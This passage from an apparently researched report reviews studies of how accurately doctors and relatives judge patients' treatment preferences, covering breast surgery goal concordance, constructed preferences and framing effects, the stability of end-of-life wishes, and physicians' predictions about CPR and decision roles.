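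The percentages imply that about 12 women had a lumpectomy when their goals pointed to a mastectomy, and about 12 had a mastectomy when their goals pointed to a lumpectomy. The match rate was lower for the women whose goals pointed to a mastectomy because there were only about 68 of them, so 12 mismatches made up a larger share. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that doctors steered women away from mastectomies they wanted.

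Surgeons could also have steered women without lowering the score, because the model is based on the same women's operations. If surgeons had talked every woman with mixed feelings into a lumpectomy, the model would have predicted lumpectomies for those women, and all of them would have counted as matches. A high score shows that women with similar goals had similar operations, but not that these were the right operations. Testing the model on a new group of women would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy, but would not solve this problem if the same surgeons had treated them.

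### Goals that patients report afterwards

The women in the larger survey answered about two and a half years after their decision. Zhang and colleagues note that patients who come through a treatment tend to favour it over the alternatives, so a woman who had had a mastectomy might well say that removing the breast had been important to her. The women in the 2011 survey had less time to change their views because they answered one to three months after surgery, but they also already knew which operation they had had.

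The best evidence against this objection comes from a 2009 study that Sepucha and colleagues describe. Researchers asked newly diagnosed women about their goals before they saw a surgeon, and the same three goals predicted their treatment. However, these women were unusually well informed because they had just used a decision aid. Of those who answered, 98% knew that survival was the same after either operation, compared with 57% of the survivors in the later survey.

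Patients who are poorly informed may get treatment that matches a goal based on a mistake. Among the survivors, 10% thought women lived longer after a mastectomy, and another 30% were unsure. Some may have known the answer when they were treated and since forgotten it. But if a woman wanted her breast removed for peace of mind because she wrongly believed it would help her live longer, a mastectomy would count as matching her goal.

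Matching also made little difference to how women felt about their decision. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 9.12 among women whose treatment matched and 9.07 among the others. Of the matched group, 91% would have the same operation again, compared with 85% of the unmatched group. Sepucha and colleagues had expected a clearer difference, and suggest that it didn't show because nearly all the women were so satisfied. The unmatched group also had only about 40 women, too few to reveal a modest difference in regret. Still, these results give no independent evidence that the score identifies the women who got the wrong operation.

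### A lower match for breast reconstruction

A later survey, *Quality of Patient Decisions About Breast Reconstruction After Mastectomy* (2017), avoided the problem of hindsight by recruiting 126 women who were still planning their mastectomies. The researchers calculated whether reconstruction suited each woman from her ratings and rankings of what mattered to her. They called a decision high-quality if the woman answered at least half the knowledge questions correctly and had the treatment that matched her preferences. Of the 120 women they could classify, 52 (43%) met both conditions.

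The score for reconstruction is less than half the 89% for breast surgery, but the breast surgery score does not depend on what the women knew. If we count only whether treatment matched preferences, the figure for reconstruction is 75 of 123 women, or 61%.

Most of the mismatches were women who had reconstruction although their answers favoured a mastectomy alone. Of the 41 women whose answers favoured reconstruction, 36 had it. Of the 82 whose answers favoured a mastectomy alone, 39 had only that and 43 also had reconstruction. Surgeons may have encouraged reconstruction too much, or the calculation may have given too little weight to something these women cared about. We cannot tell which from a survey of patients alone. The results do show that a high match rate for one decision may not extend to another, even among women with the same disease.

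### Care for seriously ill patients

Researchers who study serious illness also measure goal concordance, but have not agreed on how. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* (Chua, Berler and colleagues, 2025) reports 44 different measures in 63 studies and lists ten ways of defining a match. Some researchers check whether the patient received a suitable treatment, and others whether the patient achieved the goal. If a dying man who wants above all to be comfortable enters a hospice but remains in pain, his care matches his goal only on the first definition.

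*Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* (Auriemma, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined the medical records of 109 hospital patients, each with at least a 50% predicted risk of dying within six months. The researchers divided each patient's care into periods, starting a new one whenever the notes described a conversation about goals. Reviewers who had not seen the goals judged whether the care in each period aimed at longer life, better functioning or comfort. The researchers then compared this aim with the patient's most recent recorded goal.

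Care matched the goal in 50% of the 398 periods and conflicted with it in 19%. In the remaining 32%, the researchers could not tell, either because nobody had recorded a conversation about goals or because the notes were unclear. Where they could tell, care matched the goal in 73% of periods. The true share could be from 50% to 81%, depending on how many of the uncertain periods matched.

This method avoids two weaknesses of the breast surgery scores. The goals were recorded before the care that the reviewers judged, and the researchers did not derive the expected treatment from what patients had received. But the goals came from clinicians' notes. If a doctor misunderstood a patient, wrote down the wrong goal and treated the patient accordingly, the study would count that care as a match.

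## The view that many preferences are formed during the consultation

Some psychologists argue that people facing an unfamiliar choice often have no settled preference, and build one from the options on offer, the wording of the question and the advice they get. They therefore doubt Mulley and colleagues' assumption that a patient has an informed preference for the doctor to discover. They also doubt the assumption, made by researchers who match treatments to goals, that the patient has goals to record.

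In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic says he thinks many preferences don't exist until people have to state them, particularly in important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about careers, homes and surgery. He compares them to the pitches in an old joke about a baseball umpire, who says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In a 2006 book of the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as making up their preferences "on the spot, using whatever cues are available", including misleading ones.

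### Gambles and road safety

If people had settled preferences, two fair ways of asking about them should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets such as these:

| | Possible win | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) |

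People were offered two bets, a safer one and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average. When they had to pick one, they chose the two about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had picked the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Someone who prefers the safer bet but prices the long shot higher can lose money without playing either. An experimenter can sell her the long shot at her own price, swap it for the safer bet, and then buy that back at the lower price she set for it.

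Slovic explains these reversals by how people set prices. They start from the amount they could win, which, like the price, is in money, and adjust too little for the odds. When he and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result with experiments designed around 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people repeated the decision, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A patient with cancer, by contrast, may make the decision only once, and she never learns how the other option would have turned out.

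In another experiment, which is closer to medicine because it involves lives, people compared two road safety programs. One saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. The researchers inferred from that number which program each person should choose, and only 4% of the inferred choices were for the one that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they work out an exact trade-off.

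This may affect some of the comparisons between doctors and patients. The Canadian researchers used the fill-in method when they asked for the smallest improvement in survival that would justify five years of hormone treatment. If the same effect applies, patients choosing directly would give survival more weight than their answers suggest.

### How doctors influence the choice

Epstein and Peters (2009) apply these ideas to medicine in *Beyond Information*. They think a patient with an ordinary cold probably has stable preferences, whereas someone who has just learned that she has cancer may have only basic values and beliefs from which to work out what she wants. They imagine two well-informed men with early prostate cancer. One avoids surgery because he fears it will spread the cancer, and the other wants surgery to get all the cancer out. Both reject watchful waiting because they feel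 doing something must be better than doing nothing.

Doctors can influence such a choice without meaning to. According to Epstein and Peters, a doctor may mention her favoured option first, make it sound like the moderate one, or describe it in a different tone of voice. She may also give the chance of survival rather than the chance of death. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Fewer chose surgery when the researchers gave the results as chances of dying rather than surviving, although the figures were equivalent.

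The medium can also affect preferences. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* (Gomes, Calanzani and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 183 members of Dutch choirs and music associations read or watched stories about places to die. Afterwards they were less favourable to dying at home and more favourable to dying in a hospice. Those who watched videos also became more favourable to nursing homes. The stories may have taught people something, so this is weaker evidence that preferences are constructed than an experiment in which only the wording changes.

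This evidence doesn't show how strongly doctors influence patients in practice. Epstein and Peters acknowledge that most of it comes from controlled experiments, and that researchers know little about what happens in real relationships between doctors and patients. Some patients also arrive with their minds made up. Lifford, Witt and colleagues (2015) analysed interviews with 35 British women aged 75 to 98 who had been offered surgery or hormone tablets for breast cancer, in *Understanding older women's decision making and coping*. Most formed a preference fairly quickly, often drawing on what had happened to friends and relatives. As soon as she knew she had cancer, one woman decided to have her breast removed.

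When preferences depend on how the options are presented, it is harder to say what counts as a preference misdiagnosis. Suppose a patient would choose surgery after one accurate and complete explanation, and tablets after another. It would be more accurate to say that she has no settled preference between the two than that she has two informed preferences. A surgeon who predicted either choice could be right or wrong depending on which explanation she heard, and the surgeon's mistake would be to assume that she had a settled preference.

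On this view, asking a patient what she wants also influences her answer. Slovic and two colleagues wrote that people who design surveys on the value of the environment work more like architects than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a similar conclusion about informed consent. If the doctor is helping to construct the preference, the doctor cannot simply hand over the facts and leave the patient responsible for the choice, but has to help deliberately without dominating the patient.

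### Learning the odds of survival

Preferences also change when patients learn something new. In *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences*, Murphy and colleagues (1994) interviewed 287 patients at a geriatrics practice in Denver, whose average age was 77. Asked whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped during an acute illness, 41% said yes. The share fell to 22% after the interviewers explained that 10–17% of such patients survive to leave hospital. Among patients aged 86 or older, only 6% wanted CPR once they knew the odds. When the question was about a chronic illness that left them less than a year to live, the share fell from 11% to 5% after patients learned that survival was 0–5%.

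At least 19 in every 100 patients changed their answers about acute illness within a few minutes, so a doctor who had correctly predicted every patient's first answer would have been wrong about those patients' later ones.

Writers sometimes cite this study as evidence that preferences are constructed, but Mulley and colleagues could explain it just as easily. A man may always have thought CPR worthwhile if it gave him an even chance of going home, and learned only in the interview that it didn't. Framing experiments are better evidence because people in them choose differently without learning anything new.

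### How stable preferences are over time

Most research on whether preferences are stable concerns care at the end of life, because patients often record their wishes long before doctors need to act on them. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an overall rate.

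*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a newer review covering 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, is less reassuring. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. Changes often accompanied a change in health or mood, or a poor understanding of the prognosis.

The two reviews' findings are closer than they seem. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if he changed his answer even once, and some researchers asked as many as seven times. Suppose that 86% of patients repeat their previous answer each time they are asked, and that the changes are independent. After five repeats, only 47% (0.86⁵) would never have changed, so more than half would count as unstable even though each answer was a good guide to the next. In the better studies, each additional round of questions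 was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed, though with only 15 studies this result is tentative.

Asking people whether their preferences have changed is a poor substitute for asking for the preferences again and comparing the answers. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (2018), van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues followed Dutch people who had written an advance directive, a document about the care they would want if they could no longer decide. After an event such as an illness or a bereavement, about 97–98% said their preferences had not changed or had become stronger, but the researchers did not compare their answers over time. In Etkind, Lovell and colleagues' *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (2020), some frail older people expected their preferences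 to stay the same and then gave different answers on the questionnaires.

### The ceiling on accuracy

If patients' answers vary, even a doctor who knows them very well will sometimes predict wrongly. The 86% used above comes from *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), a study in which 85 people aged 65 or older in Granada, Spain, said whether they would want treatment in six situations. Eighteen months later, 86% had not changed their preferences. One can see what such a rate implies by treating it as the chance that a patient answers the same yes-or-no question the same way twice, and assuming that nobody can foresee the changes.

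Suppose first that every patient has a usual answer and gives it with probability *q*. Two answers match if both are the usual one or if neither is:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.86, so *q* ≈ 0.92

A doctor who knew everyone's usual answer would therefore be right 92% of the time, and no predictor could do better.

The ceiling on doctors' accuracy is lower if the instability is concentrated in a few patients. Suppose 72% of patients never waver and the other 28% answer as if by coin toss. Half of the second group would repeat their first answer by luck, so 86% of all patients (72% + 14%) would answer the same way twice. The best possible doctor would correctly judge all of the steady patients and half of the others, which is also 86%. Other mixtures of steady and unsteady patients give a ceiling between 86% and 92%.

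A doctor who scored 75% in such a study would be 11 to 17 percentage points below the best possible score, rather than 25. But that ceiling would be higher if she could anticipate some of the changes, perhaps because she knew about a new diagnosis. It would probably also be higher if she and the patient answered in the same week, since much can change for an older patient in 18 months. To find the right ceiling for a study, researchers would need to ask its patients the same question twice, over an interval that suits the prediction.

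For some questions, the ceiling on accuracy may be far lower. Etkind and colleagues asked frail older people in London up to three times over six months which goal of care mattered most to them. The top goal changed 66% of the times they asked again, so anyone relying on the previous answer would have been right only about a third of the time.

### Whether values are steadier than choices

One reply is that doctors should pay less attention to choices between treatments and more to the values behind them. A woman may change her mind about an operation several times while always caring most about staying in her own home. A doctor who knew this could work out what she would want in a situation neither of them had foreseen.

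Etkind and colleagues provide some support for this. Besides choosing a top goal, their participants rated the importance of six goals from 0 to 4. For five of the goals, including comfort and independence, at least 80% of participants never changed their rating by more than one point, compared with 61% for extending life. In interviews, preferences that agreed with a person's values also seemed less likely to change. However, most participants rated nearly all the goals as important, and when a treatment would serve one goal but work against another, patients need to know which matters more to them. The unstable rankings suggest that many had no firm answer. Some may simply have cared about two goals almost equally, in which case a doctor who served either would do little harm.

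In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, Howard, Bansback and colleagues (2017) tested whether patients' values predict their treatment choices. They asked 810 patients aged 50 or older in Canadian family practices to rate the importance of values such as living as long as possible and avoiding machines, and to choose how much treatment they would want if they needed life support. The ratings had almost no relation to the choices, with correlations of only 0.03 to 0.13 in strength, where 1 would be a perfect match. Patients also did not treat the values as competing. Those who cared more about living as long as possible cared, if anything, slightly more about comfort too.

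These patients were mostly well and considering a remote possibility. Half or more gave the maximum rating to comfort, time with family and not having a prolonged death, so the ratings could not distinguish them. In the breast surgery research, by contrast, women's goals predicted their operations well, but those goals concerned the choice itself, such as keeping the breast or avoiding radiation. A doctor probably learns more by asking about the consequences that differ between the options than by asking what matters in life.

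Patients' goals can change too. Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often patients changed their overall goals and their treatment preferences. In Stegmann, Brandenbarg and colleagues' *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer* (2021), 12 of 14 patients in the late phase of their disease changed their goals, compared with 4 of 15 in the early phase. The samples are very small, but the results fit Epstein and Peters's suggestion that values may shift as patients get sicker. If values do shift this way, an old record of them may be least reliable late in an illness, when doctors most need it.

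### Leaving the decision to the doctor

A patient with no settled preference may ask the doctor to decide. The doctor can still misjudge her, because wanting to hand over the decision is itself a preference about her role, and the doctor can misread it or help to create it. Someone who says "whatever you think best" may trust the doctor completely, be exhausted, or not realize that the choice depends on what she values. In the last case, she might want to take part once she understood.

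People also ask for advice without giving up the decision. One woman in Lifford and colleagues' study had asked her son-in-law whether to have the operation or the tablets, but told the interviewer, "I didn't say I would go with what he said". A doctor who heard the same question might have taken it as permission to choose for her. Another woman thought she would have liked a choice, which she said nobody had given her, but she had no preferred treatment: "I don't know what I would of chosen though".

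Doctors can also err by giving too little guidance. Epstein and Peters call sending patients home to think over a decision alone "abandonment dressed as autonomy". When one patient's son asked her doctor what he would recommend if she were the doctor's own wife, the doctor said he couldn't answer and that the decision was the patient's. That answer respects patients who want to decide alone, but may leave those who want guidance without any.

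There is little research on whether such wishes last. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, includes only three studies of preferences about decision-making. Even a patient who always wants her doctor to choose still cares about the result. To choose well for her, the doctor has to judge how much hardship she would accept to live longer, and may get that wrong.

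## How often doctors misjudge individual patients

Studies have compared doctors' predictions with their own patients' answers since the 1980s. Most are about treatment to keep a very ill patient alive, which doctors and relatives often have to decide on when the patient no longer can. A few are about the patient's goals or preferred role in making decisions. The doctors were usually right more often than wrong, but in most studies they did little better than chance.

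### Life-sustaining treatment

In *Physicians' and spouses' predictions of elderly patients' resuscitation preferences*, Uhlmann, Pearlman and Cain (1988) studied 258 elderly outpatients and 105 primary care physicians. The patients said whether they would want CPR, and whether they would want CPR and a ventilator, in three situations: in their current health, after a stroke, and with chronic lung disease. For five of these six decisions, the physicians' predictions were no more accurate than chance.

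Other studies have used the same design. *Substituted judgment* (Seckler, Meier and colleagues, 1991) asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want CPR in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. *Physicians' Predictions of Elderly Outpatients' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Druley, Ditto and colleagues, 1993) asked 17 family physicians in Akron, Ohio, what their patients would want in a coma or with severe dementia. The largest comparison is *Preferences for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Teno, Hakim and colleagues, 1995), which uses data from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill patients in five American hospitals. Relatives answered for some of those patients, so some doctors' answers were compared with a relative's answer instead of the patient's own.

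| Study | Patients | Decision | Result for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uhlmann and colleagues | 258 elderly outpatients | CPR, with or without a ventilator | No better than chance in 5 of 6 decisions |
| Seckler and colleagues | Chronically ill elderly patients | CPR | 59–88% agreement (range includes relatives); kappa 0.3 or less |
| Druley and colleagues | 57 elderly outpatients | CPR and artificial feeding | 61–75% agreement; kappa 0.05–0.12 |
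| Teno and colleagues | 2,636 seriously ill hospital patients | CPR | Just over two-thirds agreement |

Agreement can be as high as 88% and kappa still low when most patients want the same thing. If 90% of patients want CPR, a doctor who predicts it for a random 90% of them will be right 82% of the time, so 88% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.33.

The Akron physicians knew what their patients wanted as a group. They predicted that 18% would want CPR in a coma, for example, and 21% did. But they often picked the wrong patients. Across all four decisions they were right about 67% of the time, and if they had simply predicted that everyone would refuse treatment, they would have been right 77% of the time. (The researchers counted patients who were unsure as wanting treatment.)

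These physicians interviewed the patients themselves after making their predictions, so they soon learned which were right. On average they got 45% of the answers right for their first patient and about 80% by their third, largely because they predicted more often that patients would refuse artificial feeding. As Druley and colleagues acknowledge, the physicians may have learned only what most patients want in such extreme situations. Always predicting refusal would have scored close to 80%, which supports that reading.

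With only 57 patients, the study could easily have missed moderate skill. The kappa of 0.10 for CPR in a coma has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.5. The larger SUPPORT study gave a clearer answer. *Physician understanding of patient resuscitation preferences* (Wenger, Phillips and colleagues, 2000) found that SUPPORT physicians understood 86% of preferences for CPR, but only 46% of preferences to forgo it.

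The 46% should be compared with the result of assigning the physicians' predictions to patients at random, not with a coin toss, because the physicians thought that most patients wanted CPR. If a third of the patients did not want it, which is roughly the share that Teno and colleagues report, the physicians must have predicted a wish for CPR in about 75% of cases. Random assignment would then have identified only 25% of the patients who wanted to forgo CPR, rather than 46%. On the same assumption, the physicians were right about 73% of all patients, with a kappa of about 0.34. That is among the best results for doctors in any paired study, although predicting that everyone wanted CPR would have been right for 67% of patients.

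Patients who did not want CPR were more likely to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR, if their physician knew their preference. They also got the order sooner and were less likely to undergo resuscitation. Some of this may be because the conversation that leads to such an order also informs the physician. After adjustment for other differences, the average hospital stay cost $20,527 when the physician knew that the patient did not want CPR, compared with $34,829 when the patient had no preference and the physician believed the patient wanted CPR.

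### Goals of treatment

A patient may refuse CPR and still want most other treatments, so some researchers ask about goals instead of specific treatments. For *Seriously ill patients' prioritized goals and their clinicians' perceptions of those goals* (2022), Modes, Engelberg and colleagues asked 252 American outpatients whether extending life or relieving pain and discomfort mattered more to them. They also asked the patients' clinicians, who were physicians and nurse practitioners, which goal they thought the patient would choose. The clinicians chose the correct goal for 60% of the patients and the wrong one for 27%, and were unsure about the other 13%.

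Unlike the Akron physicians, these clinicians also misjudged the patients as a group. Comfort was the priority of 78% of the patients, but the clinicians named it for only 51%. Answering "comfort" for every patient would have raised their accuracy by 18 percentage points. The clinicians' answers still contained some information about individuals. Of the 218 definite answers, 69% were right, and the published totals imply a kappa of about 0.3.

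Accuracy in ordinary practice could be lower. Nearly half of the patients and clinicians had received tips meant to start a conversation about goals, and only 22% of eligible clinicians took part. The researchers also left out the 94 patients who were unsure of their own goal, a quarter of those who answered the question, so the 60% applies only to patients who knew their goal.

In the Dutch thyroid cancer trial, Koot and colleagues asked about a similar trade-off in two ways. Physicians misjudged whether 18 of 57 patients would accept any treatment that could prolong life (kappa 0.32). They did worse at predicting whether patients would refuse a life-prolonging treatment if its complications prevented them from leading a normal life. They were right about only 32 patients (56%, kappa 0.03), while predicting that every patient would refuse would have been right for 63%. With so few patients,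 chance may explain part of the difference between the two questions. Still, a physician who seems to know a patient's values on one question may do much worse when researchers word it differently.

### The patient's role in the decision

Doctors scored lowest in a study of the role patients wanted in treatment decisions. In *Patient preferences versus physician perceptions of treatment decisions in cancer care* (Bruera and colleagues, 2001), 78 patients at a palliative care clinic chose one of five roles, from making the decision themselves to leaving it to the physician. Their physicians correctly identified the patient's choice in 38% of cases. When the researchers merged the five roles into three (active, shared and passive), agreement rose to 45%, with a kappa of 0.14.

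Those percentages are low partly because it is harder to be right when a question has more possible answers. Based on the kappa, chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement on the three roles, so the physicians did nine percentage points better than chance. The Dutch oncologists who judged whether patients wanted to know their prognosis were right more often, at 55%, but did only three points better than chance.

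Most other research on roles does not test doctors' predictions. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* (Brom, Hopmans and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 44 papers comparing the role patients wanted with the one they felt they had. On average, the two matched for 60% of patients, but the figure ranged from 31% to 97% across groups. In 36 groups, most of the patients with a mismatch wanted more involvement, and in nine groups, most wanted less.

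Some of these mismatches probably occurred because a doctor misread the patient, but a doctor may also know that a patient wants to share the decision and still not make time for it. In the Japanese myeloma survey by Hanamoto and colleagues, 44.5% of patients wanted to decide together with their physician at the start of treatment, yet the most common arrangement in practice was to leave every decision to the physician (33.2%). The physicians may or may not have known what those patients preferred.

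The average match was also higher in studies that recorded the preferred role after the decision (63%) than in those that recorded it before (53%). Some patients may have come to prefer the role they had been given, just as women who have had a mastectomy may come to see it as what they wanted.

### Doctors' and patients' confidence

Mulley and colleagues claimed that doctors overrate their skill at judging patients' preferences, but they cited no survey to support this. A survey by Uhlmann and colleagues supports the claim for life-sustaining treatment. More than three-quarters of the physicians and spouses in that study believed that their predictions were accurate.

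Patients are also confident that others know their wishes. In the study by Seckler and colleagues, 90% expected their physician to represent their wishes accurately, and 87% expected the same of their family. Yet only 7% had ever discussed resuscitation with their physician, and 16% with a relative. Some of this trust may have been reasonable, since agreement reached 88% in one comparison, though only 59% in another. But if doctors are right mainly because they know what most patients want, a patient with unusual wishes has little reason to expect her doctor to know them.

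Doctors may feel confident because they know a lot about patients in general, as the Akron physicians and the German HIV specialists did. They could easily mistake this for knowing what each patient wants.

Professionals seem to be less confident about predicting the preferences of patients they don't know. Morris, Van Niman and colleagues (1995), in *Health Care Professionals' Accuracy in Predicting Patients' Preferred Code Status*, gave 48 physicians, nurses and other staff written profiles of 12 residents of a long-term care facility. Half of the residents had chosen resuscitation. The staff rated their own accuracy at 5 out of 10 on average, and they predicted the residents' choices correctly 54% of the time. The studies measured confidence differently, so the comparison is loose, but getting to know a patient may increase a doctor's confidence more than her accuracy.

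### Spouses, relatives and nurses

Spouses did somewhat better than physicians in the study by Uhlmann and colleagues. Their predictions were no better than chance in three of the six decisions, compared with five for the physicians. The smaller sample of 90 spouses can't explain this difference, because a smaller sample makes it harder to show that predictions beat chance. But the spouses overestimated how much the patients wanted resuscitation in all six decisions, and clearly so in the three that involved a ventilator.

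Coppola and colleagues (2001), in *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions*, also found relatives more accurate than doctors. Twenty-four primary care physicians predicted which of four treatments 82 elderly patients would want in nine imagined illnesses. Seventeen emergency and critical care physicians who had never met the patients made the same predictions, and were the least accurate when they had no written instructions from the patient. Knowing the patient therefore seems to help, though not consistently. Seckler and colleagues found that neither doctors nor relatives predicted well.

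In a SUPPORT study of more than 1,700 patients and 1,500 nurses, the nurses understood patients' wishes no better than relatives or physicians did, according to the news report *Do nurses always know patients' preferences?* (1997). Ann Louise Puopolo, the former intensive care nurse who led the study, had expected nurses to know more than doctors, since nurses spend more time with hospital patients. Uhlmann, Pearlman and Cain also compared nurses with physicians in 1989. Morris and colleagues report that neither group had a systematic understanding of elderly outpatients' wishes about resuscitation.

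### Why doctors guess wrong

One possible cause is projection, in which doctors assume that patients want what the doctors themselves would want. Schneiderman, Kaplan and colleagues (1997) examined this in *Do Physicians' Own Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Influence Their Perceptions of Patients' Preferences?* Their 1993 study had found that physicians misjudged patients' preferences and substituted their own. That earlier study covered CPR, indefinite ventilator use, indefinite artificial feeding, and hospitalization for pneumonia.

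To test for projection, researchers need to know what the doctor would choose for herself, what she predicts the patient wants, and what the patient actually wants. If her prediction is closer to her own choice than to the patient's, projection is a plausible explanation. But her experience might have shaped both her choice and her prediction. A doctor who has watched many people suffer on ventilators may refuse one for herself and also expect her patients to refuse, without reasoning from her own wishes.

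Projection should also push errors in a particular direction. In *Preferences of Physicians and Their Patients for End-of-Life Care*, 78 physicians and 831 of their patients said which of six treatments they would want if they were terminally ill. The physicians wanted five of the six less often than the patients did. If doctors like these projected, they would underestimate how much treatment their patients wanted. The physicians studied by Uhlmann and colleagues did underestimate how much treatment their patients would want after a stroke or with chronic lung disease.

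The SUPPORT physicians and the clinicians in the study by Modes and colleagues mostly made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much patients wanted CPR or longer life. Projection can explain this only if those doctors wanted more treatment for themselves than their patients did. The doctors may instead have assumed that patients would want whatever the doctors recommended. In the pancreatic cancer study by Graus and colleagues, clinicians usually preferred the same treatment as patients who favoured chemotherapy, but agreed much less often with patients who later chose only supportive care. However, these clinicians were stating their own preference rather than predicting the patient's.

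There is better evidence that doctors infer wishes from a patient's age and prognosis. In SUPPORT, physicians were more likely to recognize a wish for CPR in younger patients, in those whose quality of life they rated higher, and in those they expected to survive six months. They were also more likely to miss these patients' wishes to forgo it. Wenger and colleagues conclude that physicians inferred preferences without asking.

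The errors Uhlmann and colleagues found also fit this explanation. Physicians in their study overestimated patients' wish for CPR in their current health and underestimated their wish for resuscitation after a stroke or with lung disease. The physicians seem to have thought that poor health would change patients' minds more than it did.

Such cues may not help much in telling one patient from another. The profiles used by Morris and colleagues included age, religion, diagnoses, mood, medications and visitors. The staff relied most often on how well the resident managed basic daily activities, and the physicians' kappa was 0.0. All the residents lived in one institution, though, and age or health might be more informative in a more varied group.

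Doctors who haven't discussed treatment preferences with a patient have to rely on cues. A Dutch study, *Life-sustaining treatment preferences in older patients when referred to the emergency department*, found that referring doctors claimed to know at least one preference about life-sustaining treatment for 45% of 348 patients. The figure was 35% for general practitioners and 88% for doctors who specialized in the care of older people. The study did not check whether the doctors were right.

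Doctors who have talked with a patient tend to be more accurate. The SUPPORT physicians more often recognized a wish to forgo CPR if they had spoken with the patient about resuscitation. In the study by Modes and colleagues, the odds that the clinician was right were 1.78 times as high if there had been a recent discussion of goals, which is equivalent to the difference between a 50% chance and a 64% chance. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. The association also does not prove that talking improved accuracy, since clinicians may find it easier to discuss goals with patients whose wishes are already clear.

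Knowing a patient longer helps less reliably. SUPPORT physicians who had known a patient longer were better at recognizing a wish to forgo CPR, but Druley and colleagues found no such benefit among patients who had seen their physician about 13 times on average. Doctors can also misjudge a patient's values after a good conversation. In the Dutch thyroid cancer trial, observers scored eight recorded consultations as skilled shared decision-making. Agreement about values tended to be better in those eight, but Koot and colleagues still describe it as minimal. They note that the physicians in these consultations did best at describing the options and asking about preferences, so even a doctor who asks well may remain unsure how a patient would weigh longer life against side effects.

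### The range of error rates

The paired studies support rough ranges for four types of preference. The table counts a clinician who was unsure as having misjudged the patient.

| Preference | Patients misjudged | Kappa | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-sustaining treatment | Mostly about 25–40% | 0.05 to about 0.34 | Several studies, mostly from 1988 to 2001 |
| Goals and values in serious illness | 32–44% | 0.03 to 0.32 | Two studies, from 2022 and 2026 |
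| Wanting to know the one-year risk of death | 45% | 0.07 | One study of 518 patients |
| Role in the decision | 55–62% | 0.14 | One study of 78 patients |

Averaging these figures into one error rate for doctors would be a mistake. The percentages depend on how many answers the question allows and how much patients agree with one another. Kappa corrects for some of this, but it also varies with the mix of patients.

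Some errors are also unavoidable because patients change their minds. About a third of the patients in the study by Modes and colleagues gave a different goal after the clinic visit than when they enrolled. The odds that the clinician was right were 2.5 times as high for patients whose goal had stayed the same. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that the ideal test of predictions about life-sustaining treatment would compare them with what patients want once they are incapacitated. Nobody can find that out, so researchers ask about imagined situations instead.

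Writers sometimes cite much larger gaps from surveys that did not compare doctors' predictions with individual patients' answers. In a Taiwanese survey by Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2015), *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, nearly 90% of patients favoured supportive care at the end of life, but only 15.8% of physicians thought their patients did. The researchers recruited two patients of each participating physician but asked the physicians about their patients in general. Almost half of the physicians said their patients had no preference. The patients, whose average age was 41, were imagining a terminal illness. The survey suggests that Taiwanese doctors underestimated the demand for supportive care, but the 74-point gap does not measure how often they misjudged individual patients.

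*Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians*, a review of research on people with several long-term illnesses, cites two studies that measured whether patients and clinicians gave the same things the same importance. Their kappas of 0.18 and 0.11 are similar to the figures for doctors' predictions, but the studies did not test whether clinicians could predict patients' priorities.

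None of the paired studies in the table asked doctors to predict a patient's choice between ordinary treatments, such as surgery and physical therapy. The studies also compared doctors' predictions with what patients said they wanted, not what they would have wanted if better informed. The evidence therefore largely excludes the operations that worry Mulley and colleagues, which patients accept but would refuse if they knew more. Nobody yet knows how often doctors misjudge individual patients in those decisions.

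## What lawyers and financial advisers get wrong about clients' aims

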